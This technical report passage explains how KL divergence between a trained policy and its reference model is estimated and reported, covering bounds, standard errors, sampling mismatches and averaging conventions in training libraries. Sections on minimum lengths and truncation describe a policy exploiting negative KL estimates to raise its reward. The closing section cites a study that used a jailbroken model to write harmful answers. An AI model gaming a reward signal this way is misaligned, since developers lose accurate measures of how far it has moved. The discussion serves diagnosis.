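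A better formula could narrow the margin by only a limited amount. About half the time, a sample of 1,000 will miss behavior that has a probability of 0.07%, and at the cap this behavior adds 23 nats. By the argument above, a valid 95% upper bound can fall below 23 nats at most 10% of the time, even if the sampled log-ratios are all zero.

The mixing also changes what the figure measures. The smoothed reference occasionally produces random tokens, and the policy may be much closer to it than to the original reference. An upper bound on the policy's divergence from the smoothed reference is therefore not an upper bound on its divergence from the original.

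Mixing some of the policy into the reference gives a tighter cap. Angell and colleagues use a similar step to keep a divergence finite when estimating rates of harmful output. Suppose a developer compares the policy with a mixture that draws a whole response from the policy one time in a million and from the reference otherwise. No log-ratio can then exceed ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats, and behavior with a probability of 0.3% adds at most 0.04 nats. But a response with a true log-ratio of 1,000 nats counts as only 13.8. The developer gets a usable upper bound on the policy's divergence from the mixture, but KL(π‖π_ref) remains unbounded.

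Assumptions about the spread of the distribution can replace a cap. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs valid finite-sample intervals for unbounded variables by restricting their moments, and Jain and colleagues mention a method that needs a limit on the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A behavior with probability 0.3% and a log-ratio far from all the others raises the kurtosis above 300. A limit of 10, for example, amounts to assuming that no such behavior exists, and a sample that lacks the behavior can't be used to check this assumption.

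### Standard errors

The standard error is the usual measure of an average's precision. It gives an approximate confidence interval if the sample is large and the distribution is well behaved, but it is easy to miscalculate when the sample contains several responses to each prompt.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the problem for test scores. Several answers to one question are not independent draws, so a standard error that pools all the answers is wrong. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error across those averages. Applied to KL, with n prompts and K responses to each, the formula is

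SE² = (B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance of the true KL between prompts and W is the average variance of the estimate between responses to the same prompt.

The film-review experiment used 512 prompts with 4,000 responses each. If the standard deviation is 3.3 nats within a prompt and 2 nats between prompts, treating all two million responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.003 nats. The correct value is 0.088, about 33 times larger. One response to each of 2,000 prompts would give a slightly smaller standard error, 0.086, with about a thousandth of the responses.

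The error is smaller with fewer responses per prompt. According to a standard formula quoted in *GYROval* (2026), pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + ρ(K − 1), where K is the number of responses in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.27, as in the example, and eight responses per prompt, the standard error is too small by a factor of 1.7. In a reading test that Miller analyzed, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

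These formulas treat the prompts as a random draw from a larger population. If a developer wants the average KL on exactly those 512 prompts, B drops out and the standard error is about 0.002 nats.

Error estimates are also less reliable when there are few prompts. *GYROval* reports that standard errors adjusted for grouping tend to be too low with fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal approximation fail in small evaluations, including those with grouped questions. Both problems may affect error estimates for a KL value logged from one training batch.

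### When the sample variance is misleading

Even a correctly grouped standard error depends on the sample variance, which can miss rare responses just as the average does. In the earlier example, the recited passage has a probability of 0.3% and a log-ratio of 1,000 nats. If the other responses average 6.7 nats with a standard deviation of 3.3, the true KL is 9.7 nats and the true standard error for 1,000 responses is 1.7. A sample of that size that misses the passage gives an estimate of about 6.7 nats with a standard error of 0.1, so the reported interval is narrow and excludes the true KL.

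That happens in only 5% of samples, but the problem is worse for a rarer and more extreme behavior. If the behavior has a probability of 0.03% and a log-ratio of 10,000 nats, it still adds 3 nats to the KL, but 74% of samples of 1,000 miss it. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value about a quarter of the time.

Amini and colleagues assume finite variance in their theorem about the exact next-token estimator. A finite KL does not guarantee this. The variance is finite if there is a maximum length and all token probabilities are positive, but it may still be very large.

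A result from Re and colleagues probably reflects an unreliable sample variance. They tested a version of k3 that fits the size of the correction to the data. With the best possible size, this version can't have a higher standard deviation than k1, since setting the correction to zero gives k1 back. Yet the fitted version had a standard deviation of 11.44 nats, against 3.32 for k1. The responses used for fitting probably lacked the extreme ratios that turned up in the evaluation.

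Some recent methods measure divergence by the spread of the log-ratios. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) monitors their variance during training and proves that the KL in either direction is about half this variance when every log-ratio is small. The paper warns that the variance of a small batch is a biased estimate of either KL. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) averages half the squared difference between two models' coordinates over a set of texts, and derives a standard error for the result. This standard error depends on fourth powers of the differences, so a few extreme texts can dominate it. Neither method gives a finite-sample upper bound on the KL.

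A developer can look for rare behavior instead of waiting for it to appear. Angell and colleagues altered models' internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered models, and reweighted the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Re and colleagues used token probabilities to estimate how often GPT-2 writes particular phrases. No target phrase of seven or more tokens appeared in 4 million samples, but their method gave an estimate for every one. Both techniques require the analyst to know what to look for, so they can reveal a suspected contribution to the KL but can't rule out others.

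### What an outsider can certify

A developer can compute both models' probabilities for any response, but someone who sees only text from the reference model can't prove that the divergence is large, even when it is.

In this report's notation, McAllester and Stratos consider an analyst who can compute π exactly, has only N independent samples from π_ref, and wants a lower bound on KL(π‖π_ref). The bound must be distribution-free, meaning it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every pair of distributions. They prove that for N ≥ 2, any such bound is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

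The proof constructs a second reference that is hard to tell from the real one, drawing from π_ref with probability 1 − 1/N and from the policy π with probability 1/N. This mixture gives every response at least 1/N of its probability under π, so no log-ratio exceeds ln N, and neither does the KL. But N samples from the mixture have at least a 1/4 chance of containing no draw from π, and in that case they have the same distribution as N samples from π_ref. An analyst who certifies a KL above ln N on real samples would therefore do so at least a quarter as often on samples from the mixture, where the claim is false.

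With a million samples from the reference, an analyst can therefore certify a KL divergence of at most about 13.8 nats, however far the policy has moved. Certifying 50 nats would take about 5 × 10^21 samples. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, state the same limit for an analyst who has only samples from both distributions.

The theorem does not apply to a developer who can read π_ref's probabilities. On responses drawn from the policy, the log-ratio would never exceed ln N with the invented reference, but it might be 50 nats every time with the real one. That is why 1,000 responses could certify 49.5 nats in the earlier example, although ln 1,000 is only 6.9.

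The limit also applies only to guarantees, so an estimate without one can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested an estimator of mutual information, which is a kind of KL divergence, on artificial data. When they fitted a model of the correct form, the estimator gave 104.2 nats, close to the true value of 106.3. An outsider may get a good estimate by fitting a model to the reference, but its accuracy depends on how well that model matches the reference.

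The opposite situation arises when a company fine-tunes an open model and sells access to the result. The reference's probabilities are then public, but outsiders see only text from the policy. The KL equals the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses minus the policy's entropy, which measures how varied those responses are. Bounding the KL from above this way therefore requires a lower bound on the entropy. McAllester and Stratos prove that distribution-free lower bounds on entropy, computed from how often samples repeat, are also limited. With a million samples, the probability that such a bound exceeds 33 nats is at most its permitted error rate plus a little over 1%. If −log π_ref(y) averages 300 nats, the resulting upper bound on the KL is usually at least 267 nats, even if fine-tuning changed nothing.

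## Do the samples come from the model being measured?

The results so far assume that the sampled responses come from the policy π. In practice they often come from a slightly different distribution, μ. Decoding settings may rule out some tokens, the weights may be a few updates old, or the program that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities from the one that scores it.

If a program averages k1 over samples from μ, the expected result is

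E_μ[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

which follows from adding and subtracting log μ(y). The average is therefore never higher than the divergence of the distribution that produced the samples. It is negative when μ is further from π than from π_ref. As an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref), it can be too high or too low.

### Truncation and temperature

Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Temperature changes every probability. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which favors tokens that were already likely.

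Suppose that three tokens are possible, with π = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and π_ref = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A program applies one of these settings when it generates tokens but ignores it when it computes log-ratios. The results, in nats, are:

| | Most likely token only | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average k1 | −0.405 | 0.024 |
| Average k3 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| KL(π‖π_ref), no setting applied | 0.081 | 0.081 |
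| KL(μ‖π_ref), setting applied to the policy | 0.511 | 0.034 |
| KL with the setting applied to both models | 0 | 0.306 |

With truncation to the most likely token, the program samples the first token every time and records ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405, however many samples it takes. The truncated policy gives that token a probability of 1, so its divergence from the reference is ln(1/0.6) = 0.511.

k3 comes close to 0.081 in both columns because the two models are similar, and it takes nearly the same value on every token (0.095 or 0.072). But under truncation the sampled policy is six times as far from the reference as that. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function that computes k3, warns that on tokens from any other source the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. A negative k1 average at least alerts the developer to a problem,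 while k3 gives no such warning.

The last row of the table applies if users would otherwise have used the reference with the same sampling setting. Lowering the temperature of both models nearly quadruples the divergence between them. Truncating both distributions can make the divergence infinite, because the policy may keep a token that the reference drops.

A program can correct for truncation by recording Z, the total probability of the tokens it kept at each step. KL(μ‖π_ref) is the average k1 plus the average of log(1/Z), which in the example is −0.405 + 0.916 = 0.511. With top-p set to 0.95, the correction is at most 0.051 nats per token, or at most 103 nats over 2,000 tokens. The total is smaller if the model is nearly certain of most tokens, since Z is then close to 1.

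*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a similar repair, made to stabilize training. The program stores which tokens truncation removed at each step and removes the same tokens from the policy's distribution during training. For KL(μ‖π_ref), a program would remove them from the policy's distribution only, because removing them from the reference's as well would give a different quantity.

### Minimum lengths, padding and rewards for negative KL

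Generation software can also forbid particular tokens. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its reinforcement learning library TRL warns that setting a minimum response length can make the KL estimate negative. The program ignores the end-of-response token until the response reaches the minimum length. If the policy still gives that token a high probability, the program has to sample from the other tokens, which have low probabilities under the policy.

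The FAQ reverses this case by giving the end-of-response token a low probability, which would raise the log-ratios. Another version, quoted in the forum post *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, describes it correctly.

Suppose the minimum length is 20 tokens. At each of the first 20 positions, the policy gives the end-of-response token a probability of 99% and the reference gives it 1%, and they agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Each of these 20 sampled tokens then has a log-ratio of ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.6, for a total of −92 nats. The sampled text has the same distribution as text sampled from the reference under the same rule, and its true divergence from the unrestricted reference is 0.2 nats.

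The training reward is r − β · KL, so a negative KL estimate increases it. With β = 0.1, the estimate for those 20 tokens adds 9.2 to the reward without any improvement in the text. Hugging Face warns that it can be much easier for a policy to exploit such an error than to learn what the reward model scores highly.

Truncation similarly makes it possible to exploit a KL penalty based on k1. The three-token policy can lower its first token's probability from 0.4 to 0.34 and still produce that token every time, while k1 falls from −0.405 to −0.568. A penalty based on k2 or k3 can't be exploited this way because neither is ever negative.

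Padding can also cause errors, as the version quoted on the forum describes. When a program generates several responses at once, it fills the finished ones with padding tokens until the longest is complete. If the code fails to exclude these positions, a log-ratio of −0.1 at each of 500 of them subtracts 50 nats from the KL estimate. For models without a padding token, the FAQ suggests using the end-of-response token instead. Code that then excludes every copy of that token will also exclude the one that ended the response, and the KL will leave out any change in how readily the policy stops.

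Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, with no top-k, top-p or minimum length. Noise can still make a single batch's k1 average negative, but an average that stays below zero over many batches is a sign that the samples don't come from π.

### Samples from an older policy

Training programs often generate a large batch of responses and update the policy several times on it. Some also generate the next batch while training continues. In both cases the responses come from an earlier policy, π_old.

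At the start of training, π_old is the reference, so the k1 average is −KL(π_ref‖π). This logged value falls as the policy moves away from the reference while training on the first batch. If the reference is (0.5, 0.5) and the policy has reached (0.9, 0.1), k1 averages −0.511 and k3 averages 1.267, while the true KL is 0.368. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that all estimators based on sampled tokens become biased in this situation.

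The standard correction is importance weighting. The program multiplies each sample's value by w = π/π_old, so that outcomes the policy now produces more often count for more. DeepSeek-AI applied it to k3 for each token:

w · (r − 1 − log r), with r = π_ref/π and w = π/π_old

In the example, "yes" has a k3 of 0.143 and a weight of 1.8, while "no" has a k3 of 2.391 and a weight of 0.2. Multiplying each k3 by its weight gives 0.257 and 0.478. Half the stale samples are "yes", so the average is 0.5 × 0.257 + 0.5 × 0.478 = 0.368, the correct value. DeepSeek-AI introduced the weight mainly to correct the gradient of the penalty. Zhang and Ba also multiply k3 by the weight to correct the gradient, but they use fresh samples, where the weight equals 1 and doesn't change the value of k3.

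With the right weights, old samples can be better than fresh ones. In the earlier example where training reduced one of two equally likely responses to one in a million, fresh samples almost always gave a k3 of 0.193 nats instead of the correct 0.693. The reference produces the rare response half the time. That response has a k3 of about 500,000 and a weight of two in a million, so its weighted value is about 1. The common response has a weighted value of 0.386, and the average of the two is 0.693.

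In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of stale weights in one setting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a teacher on its own responses, and estimated KL(μ‖π) from the probabilities that the generating program and the trainer gave to the same tokens. The estimate was 0.0008 nats per token with current weights, and 0.0028 when the weights could be up to eight updates old. The updates were small, and larger ones would produce a larger gap. The divergence between the starting model and the model after 100 updates was 0.082 nats per token.

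### Weights for tokens or whole responses

A token weight compares how likely π and π_old are to produce the next token after a given prefix. It doesn't correct for how often each prefix appears, which also differs between the two policies.

In the two-token example, the per-response KL is 0.405 nats if the second difference follows "no" and 0.699 if it follows "yes". Suppose the samples come from the reference, so that half of them begin with "no" instead of a tenth. Token weights give the right divergence at each prefix, but they average the second divergence over the reference's prefixes instead of the fine-tuned model's. The result is 0.368 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.552 nats in both cases.

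The exact next-token estimator sums over the vocabulary, so it needs no token weights, but it gives the same wrong values when the prefixes come from π_old.

Weighting each sample by the probability of the whole response also corrects the prefixes. But this weight is a product of one ratio per token, so on long responses a few samples can dominate the average. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that training code generally uses token weights or no weights for this reason.

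Yu, Wang and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the model parameters in the generating program, then estimated how many responses, each weighted as a whole, would carry as much information as one response from the right distribution. With responses averaging 7,538 tokens, the estimate was about 10^27. Their formula uses the exponential of the per-response KL, and for the ordinary mismatch of 0.0008 nats per token it gives about 400 responses.

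Even token weights can be unstable. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. For one such model, the paper's bound on the squared error of the gradient was more than twenty times higher with exact token weights than with no correction.

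Programs often cap the weights to limit this variance. Because k3 is never negative, capping its weights can only lower the estimate, which is a problem for a KL budget.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Large training systems usually generate responses with one program, the rollout engine, and compute gradients with another, the trainer. The two load the same weights but give slightly different probabilities, because they add numbers in different orders and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order.

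Most training uses a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and so does adding another 0.003. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds to 1.0078. Programs often add in higher precision and round only the final result, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

The order of additions depends on how each program divides up the work, which can change with the number of responses processed together or the number of GPUs. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that a rollout engine processes a response one token at a time, while a trainer processes all of the response's tokens in parallel.

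In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can change which subnetworks process a token, and the error then spreads through the later layers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found many more extreme differences in a mixture-of-experts model than in a conventional model, where the differences stayed close to zero.

The figure of 0.0008 nats per token comes from vLLM, a widely used rollout engine, in its standard 16-bit configuration. Over a response of 16,384 tokens, the longest allowed in the experiment, the divergence between two programs running the same weights is 0.0008 × 16,384 ≈ 13 nats. This is more than the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set for entire training runs on short responses. At the average response length of 7,538 tokens, the divergence is about 6 nats.

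How this affects the logged KL depends on where the probabilities come from.

If the trainer computes the probabilities for both the policy and the reference, an untrained policy has a KL of zero. After training, the k1 average is lower than KL(μ‖π_ref) by the mismatch, which is 13 nats for the longest responses. The average may still be close to KL(π‖π_ref) if the engine's rounding errors are unrelated to what training has changed.

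If the engine supplies the policy's probabilities and the trainer supplies the reference's, the average is an unbiased estimate of KL(μ‖π_ref). But an untrained policy then appears to have moved 13 nats on the longest responses. Using the engine for both models doesn't fully remove this discrepancy. When Yu, Wang and colleagues had vLLM rescore its own responses, the two sets of probabilities differed by 0.00057 nats per token, or 9 nats over 16,384 tokens.

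The mismatch was small compared with the 0.082 nats per token that the model moved over 100 updates in the same study. In a run that moved its model by only 0.001 nats per token, the mismatch would be about as large as the movement.

### Making the engine and the trainer agree

Some developers have rewritten the software so that the engine and the trainer give bit-for-bit identical probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents VeXact, a rollout engine that shares the trainer's model code. VeXact also fixes the order of additions, so the result for one response doesn't depend on how many others the engine processes at the same time. This makes it somewhat slower.

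Even when the order of additions is fixed across batch sizes, it can still change with the number of GPUs. Rollout engines often split a layer's calculations across several GPUs and add the partial results, while the trainer may not split them at all. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by arranging the additions in a fixed binary tree. The tree covers additions within each GPU and between GPUs, so the order is the same on one, two, four or eight GPUs. With this change, vLLM and the trainer gave identical probabilities.

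Qi and colleagues propose a simpler change that makes the probabilities closer but not necessarily identical. They replace BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, whose numbers are spaced eight times more finely but cover a much smaller range. Standard training software can already handle the smaller range, so the switch takes only a few lines of code.

Exact matching works only if both programs use the same weights at the same precision, so it can't remove the effect of stale weights or of quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Yu, Wang and colleagues measured a mismatch of 0.64 nats per token on their 7-billion-parameter model when the engine used an 8-bit format in every layer, and the engine's answers were almost never correct. Keeping the first and last layers in 16 bits reduced the mismatch to 0.01. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a mismatch of about 0.01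 even with every layer in 8 bits.

A developer who trains a model in one format and serves it in another therefore needs to measure the served version. A KL computed from the trainer's probabilities can be accurate for π even when users receive responses from a quite different μ.

The VeXact experiments show how such a gap can go unnoticed. In one run with vLLM, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. With VeXact in the same setup, it stayed near 0.93. During the decline, the logged KL between the current policy and the one from before the latest updates stayed almost flat. The trainer had computed both sets of probabilities, so the logged KL couldn't include the difference between the trainer's probabilities and vLLM's.

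One way to detect the gap is to average log μ − log π over the sampled tokens, where μ is the probability with which the engine drew each token. This average estimates KL(μ‖π) and includes the combined effects of temperature, truncation, stale weights and software differences. Adding it to the k1 average gives an estimate of KL(μ‖π_ref). DeepSeek-AI computes the average of log μ − log π for each response and excludes some responses from training when it is too high.

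### Rounding when the models are nearly equal

Rounding can also distort the KL calculation itself. *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that subtracting two nearly equal log-probabilities can erase the difference between them. In one example, the log-ratio is 10^−8 and the two log-probabilities are close to −1. In 32-bit arithmetic both log-probabilities round to the same number, so the computed log-ratio is zero, and so are k1, k2 and k3.

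k3 loses further precision when a program adds the log-ratio to r − 1. The two nearly cancel when the models are close, and a rounding error in r can be bigger than what remains. If a program works in BF16 throughout and the log-ratio is 0.03, r rounds to 0.96875, and k3, which should never be negative, comes out at −0.0012 instead of 0.0004.

The sum over the whole vocabulary has a similar problem, because its positive and negative terms are much larger than their total. Amos avoids this by adding π_ref − π to each token's term. This is the k3 correction applied to the whole vocabulary. It leaves the total unchanged and makes every term non-negative. He also subtracts the models' raw scores before converting them to log-probabilities, and uses a series expansion for small log-ratios. Some of these methods fail when the distributions are far apart, so a program needs the ordinary formula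 as a fallback.

In 32-bit arithmetic, these errors are too small to affect a KL budget. The ordinary k3 formula is off by about 10% when log-ratios are near 0.001, where the KL is 5 × 10^−7 nats per token, or 0.001 nats over 2,000 tokens. Amos tested the arithmetic errors but did not measure their effect on training. He notes that large relative errors may be tiny in absolute terms, and that the reward may dominate the update when the policy is still close to the reference.

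Lower precision is more of a concern. Suppose a model's raw scores lie between 16 and 32, where BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, and the program rounds the policy's scores and the reference's independently. Rounding then adds an average of about 0.0007 nats to the exact divergence at a position with two equally likely tokens, or 1.3 nats over 2,000 such positions. That is enough to matter if the budget is a few nats. Positions where the next token is nearly certain add much less.

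Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested a cap on token weights. For tokens that the model was nearly certain of, the cap was narrower than the spacing between the stored log-probabilities, so it acted on rounding errors. When they widened the cap to match the spacing, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 29.0% to 34.8%.

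## Is the figure per token or per response, and how does length change it?

A batch of sampled responses gives a log-ratio for every token, and a program must reduce these thousands of values to one number. Programs use at least three different averages, and people report all of them as "KL".

Suppose the policy writes one response of 100 tokens and one of 900, and the log-ratios in each response sum to 5 nats.

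- The mean sum per response adds up the log-ratios within each response and averages the totals. Here it is (5 + 5)/2 = 5 nats.
- The mean over all tokens divides the sum of all the log-ratios by the number of tokens. Here it is 10/1,000 = 0.01 nats per token.
- The mean of per-response means averages within each response first, which gives 0.05 and 0.0056, and then averages those two values. Here it is 0.028 nats per token.

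Only the mean sum per response estimates the per-response KL, by the chain rule. The other two figures are both per-token KLs, but one is almost three times the other on the same data because the mean of per-response means weights both responses equally, and the shorter response has nine times as much divergence per token. They would agree if all responses had the same length, or if divergence per token were unrelated to length.

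A reader can often recognize a per-response figure by its size, but 0.01 and 0.028 look like the same kind of number unless the reader knows how the software computes them.

### What training libraries log and penalize

Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the TRL code for GRPO, computes k3 for each token and logs an average under the name "kl". In the April 2026 version, each GPU averages over all the tokens it processes, and the program then averages the GPUs' results with equal weight. The logged value therefore depends on how the program divides the responses among GPUs. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and another has 900, and the k3 values in each sum to 5 nats. If one GPU processes both responses together, the log shows 0.01. If two GPUs process one each, it shows 0.028. Earlier versions of the trainer averaged within each response first and logged the result under the same name, so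 they would have logged 0.028 in both cases.

The penalty can use a different average from the log. The code adds β times k3 to the loss at each token, and a setting called the loss type determines how it averages the loss:

- "grpo" takes the mean of per-response means.
- "dapo" takes the mean over all tokens in the whole batch. The name comes from DAPO, a later variant of GRPO.
- "dr_grpo" divides the total by the number of responses times the maximum response length. With a maximum of 2,000 tokens, the example gives 10/(2 × 2,000) = 0.0025.

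The reward term goes through the same division, so the choice changes how much each response counts but not the weight of KL relative to reward within a response. Under "grpo", a token in the 900-token response has a ninth of the weight of a token in the 100-token response. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for this code, repeats the DAPO paper's criticism that such averaging penalizes long responses too little.

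The same page gives a default β of zero, citing several studies that found the KL term not essential for GRPO. TRL logs "kl" only when β is not zero, so a GRPO run with the default settings produces no KL figure.

TRL also has a trainer for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes the metric "objective/kl" as the mean KL divergence between the current policy and the reference, but doesn't give a unit. It describes another metric, "objective/non_score_reward", as β times the sum of the per-token values in a response. If β is fixed, a reader can divide the size of that metric by β to get the mean sum per response.

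verl, a reinforcement learning library from ByteDance, offers four averages. For the two example responses, they give:

| Setting in verl | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "token-mean" (default) | Total divided by the number of tokens | 0.01 |
| "seq-mean-token-mean" | Mean within each response, then across responses | 0.028 |
| "seq-mean-token-sum" | Sum within each response, then mean across responses | 5 |
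| "seq-mean-token-sum-norm" | The same, divided by a constant (here 2,000) | 0.0025 |

The highest result is 2,000 times the lowest, although the models and the responses are the same. *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现*, a Chinese blog post that reproduces parts of the library's code, shows that when the KL is a term in the loss, the program applies the chosen setting and logs the result as "kl_loss", so the logged average is the same as the penalized one.

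Developers can also put the penalty into the reward. verl then subtracts β times the log-ratio at each token from that token's reward. Over a response, these deductions add up to β times the whole response's log-ratio, as in Ziegler and colleagues' formula. The run therefore penalizes a per-response quantity, whatever average appears in its log.

Some metrics with "KL" in their names don't involve the reference model. In verl, "actor/ppo_kl" is the mean log-ratio per token between the policy before the latest updates and the current one. It can stay tiny throughout a run while the policy moves far from the reference in many small steps. TRL's PPO trainer has a similar metric, "policy/approxkl_avg", and Hugging Face warns readers not to confuse it with "objective/kl".

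The term "sequence-level KL" is also ambiguous about the unit. It often means the per-response KL, but in TRL's GRPO code, the comment "Sequence-level Mean KL" appears above a line that divides each response's sum by its length, which gives a per-token average. TRL uses this average to exclude responses that come from too different a policy, following the method in *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

PyTorch's k3 function returns one value per token and leaves the averaging to the developer. Other libraries, such as OpenRLHF, may have their own averaging conventions, and any of these can change between versions. A published KL value is therefore hard to interpret without either the formula for the average or the metric's name and the software version.

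### How the figure changes when responses get longer

The per-token KL can fall while the per-response KL rises. Suppose that early in training the policy writes 300-token responses at a KL of 0.02 nats per token, and later it writes 2,000-token responses at 0.01 nats per token. The per-response KL rises from 0.02 × 300 = 6 nats to 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 nats. A developer who watches only the per-token value may conclude that the policy is returning to the reference.

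Extra text that both models predict equally well lowers the per-token figure. If a policy learns to copy out the question before answering, and both models predict the copied tokens almost perfectly, those tokens add almost nothing to the summed KL but still count in the denominator. A response with 6 nats over 300 tokens has 0.02 nats per token, and adding 300 copied tokens lowers that to about 0.01.

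A large change in length doesn't have to mean a large divergence. As a simple model, suppose the reference ends its response with a probability of 1% after each token, so that it writes 100 tokens on average. The policy ends with a probability of 0.5% and writes 200 tokens on average, but otherwise the two models agree. The divergence at each position is

0.005 · ln(0.005/0.01) + 0.995 · ln(0.995/0.99) = 0.00155 nats

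and over 200 tokens this comes to 0.31 nats. Doubling the average length therefore costs less than moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) on a single choice between "yes" and "no". A tenfold increase costs 6.7 nats. The cost would be higher if the reference's responses to a given prompt were all about the same length, because a response of twice that length would then be very unlikely under the reference.

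Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether length can serve as a proxy for KL. They used direct preference optimization to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. They tried three values of β and three strengths of length penalty, including zero, and measured length on 256 sampled answers. Average answer length correlated only weakly with KL from the reference. Some runs with a low β and a length penalty produced answers about as long as those from runs with β = 0.5, but had a significantly higher KL.

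Park and colleagues suggest that people's preferences depend on several factors and that length explains only part of the KL. Their design also affects the correlation. Without the length penalty, models with a lower β wrote longer answers, so length and KL probably rose together. The penalty shortened the answers without undoing the other changes. The weak correlation shows that a developer can't infer the KL from answer length, but it is consistent with the chain rule, by which every additional token adds zero or more to the per-response KL.

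The answers in this experiment were also short. The preferred answers in the training data averaged 80 tokens for conversations and 38 for summaries. Models trained to reason write far more, so the choice between per-token and per-response figures matters more for them. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes settings modeled on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, with a maximum response of 32,768 tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of that length would accumulate 328 nats, while the 24-token continuations in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues would accumulate 0.24.

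Yu, Wang and colleagues measured a KL that also looks small per token, at 0.082 nats after 100 updates. If that figure applies to responses of 7,538 tokens, the average length in their experiments, the KL per response is about 620 nats.

Reasoning models also vary more in response length, since an easy problem may take a few hundred tokens and a hard one tens of thousands. This can widen the gap between the two per-token averages. If one response has 500 tokens and another has 30,000, and the log-ratios in each sum to 5 nats, the mean over all tokens is 0.00033 nats and the mean of the per-response means is 0.0051 nats, about 15 times as high.

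### What the maximum length leaves out

Training programs stop a response when it reaches a maximum length, so the KL estimate covers only the tokens up to that point. Since next-token divergences are never negative, a length limit can't raise the per-response KL.

Suppose the two models differ by 0.01 nats per token at every position and the limit is 2,000 tokens per response. Seventy percent of responses end on their own, after 1,000 tokens on average. The other 30% are cut off at the limit and would otherwise have continued to 6,000 tokens. The average length with the limit is 1,300 tokens, so the measured per-response KL is 13 nats. Without the limit, the average length would be 2,500 tokens and the KL would be 25 nats. The per-token KL is 0.01 nats in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it that responses were cut off.

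Some developers exclude truncated responses from training. TRL has an option for this, and Hugging Face notes that the logged entropy then leaves out tokens from those responses. The Hugging Face code applies the same mask when it averages the KL, so the KL leaves them out too. In the example, the remaining responses average 1,000 tokens and have a KL of 10 nats. This value describes only the responses that finished within the length limit, which probably come mostly from easier prompts.

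Reasoning models usually write their reasoning before their answer, so if the program cuts a response off partway, the missing part may include the answer. The KL value then doesn't measure any change in how the policy answers after long reasoning. It also leaves out behavior that develops late, such as endless repetition.

Whether this is an error depends on the length limit users will have. If they have the same limit, they will receive the truncated responses, and 13 nats is the right value. If their limit is higher, the logged figure is too low, and nobody can correct it from the log alone. TRL reports the share of truncated responses as "completions/clipped_ratio". When that share is close to zero, the limit hardly affects the average unless the few truncated responses would have been extremely long.

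### Where in a response the models differ

To convert a KL value from one response length to another, you need to know roughly where in the response the divergence occurs. Suppose training has mainly changed how responses begin, so that the first five tokens contribute 4 nats in total and each later token contributes 0.001 nats.

| Response length | Per-response KL | Per-token KL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 4.1 nats | 0.041 |
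| 2,000 tokens | 6.0 nats | 0.0030 |

A developer who measured 0.041 nats per token on 100-token responses and multiplied by 2,000 to estimate the total for a 2,000-token response would get 82 nats instead of 6. Multiplying the 0.0030 nats per token measured on 2,000-token responses by 100 would give 0.3 nats for a 100-token response instead of 4.1.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, then computed KL(π_aligned‖π_base) for the next token at each position of those answers. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They write that "most of the KL 'budget'" for safety training goes to those first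 tokens.

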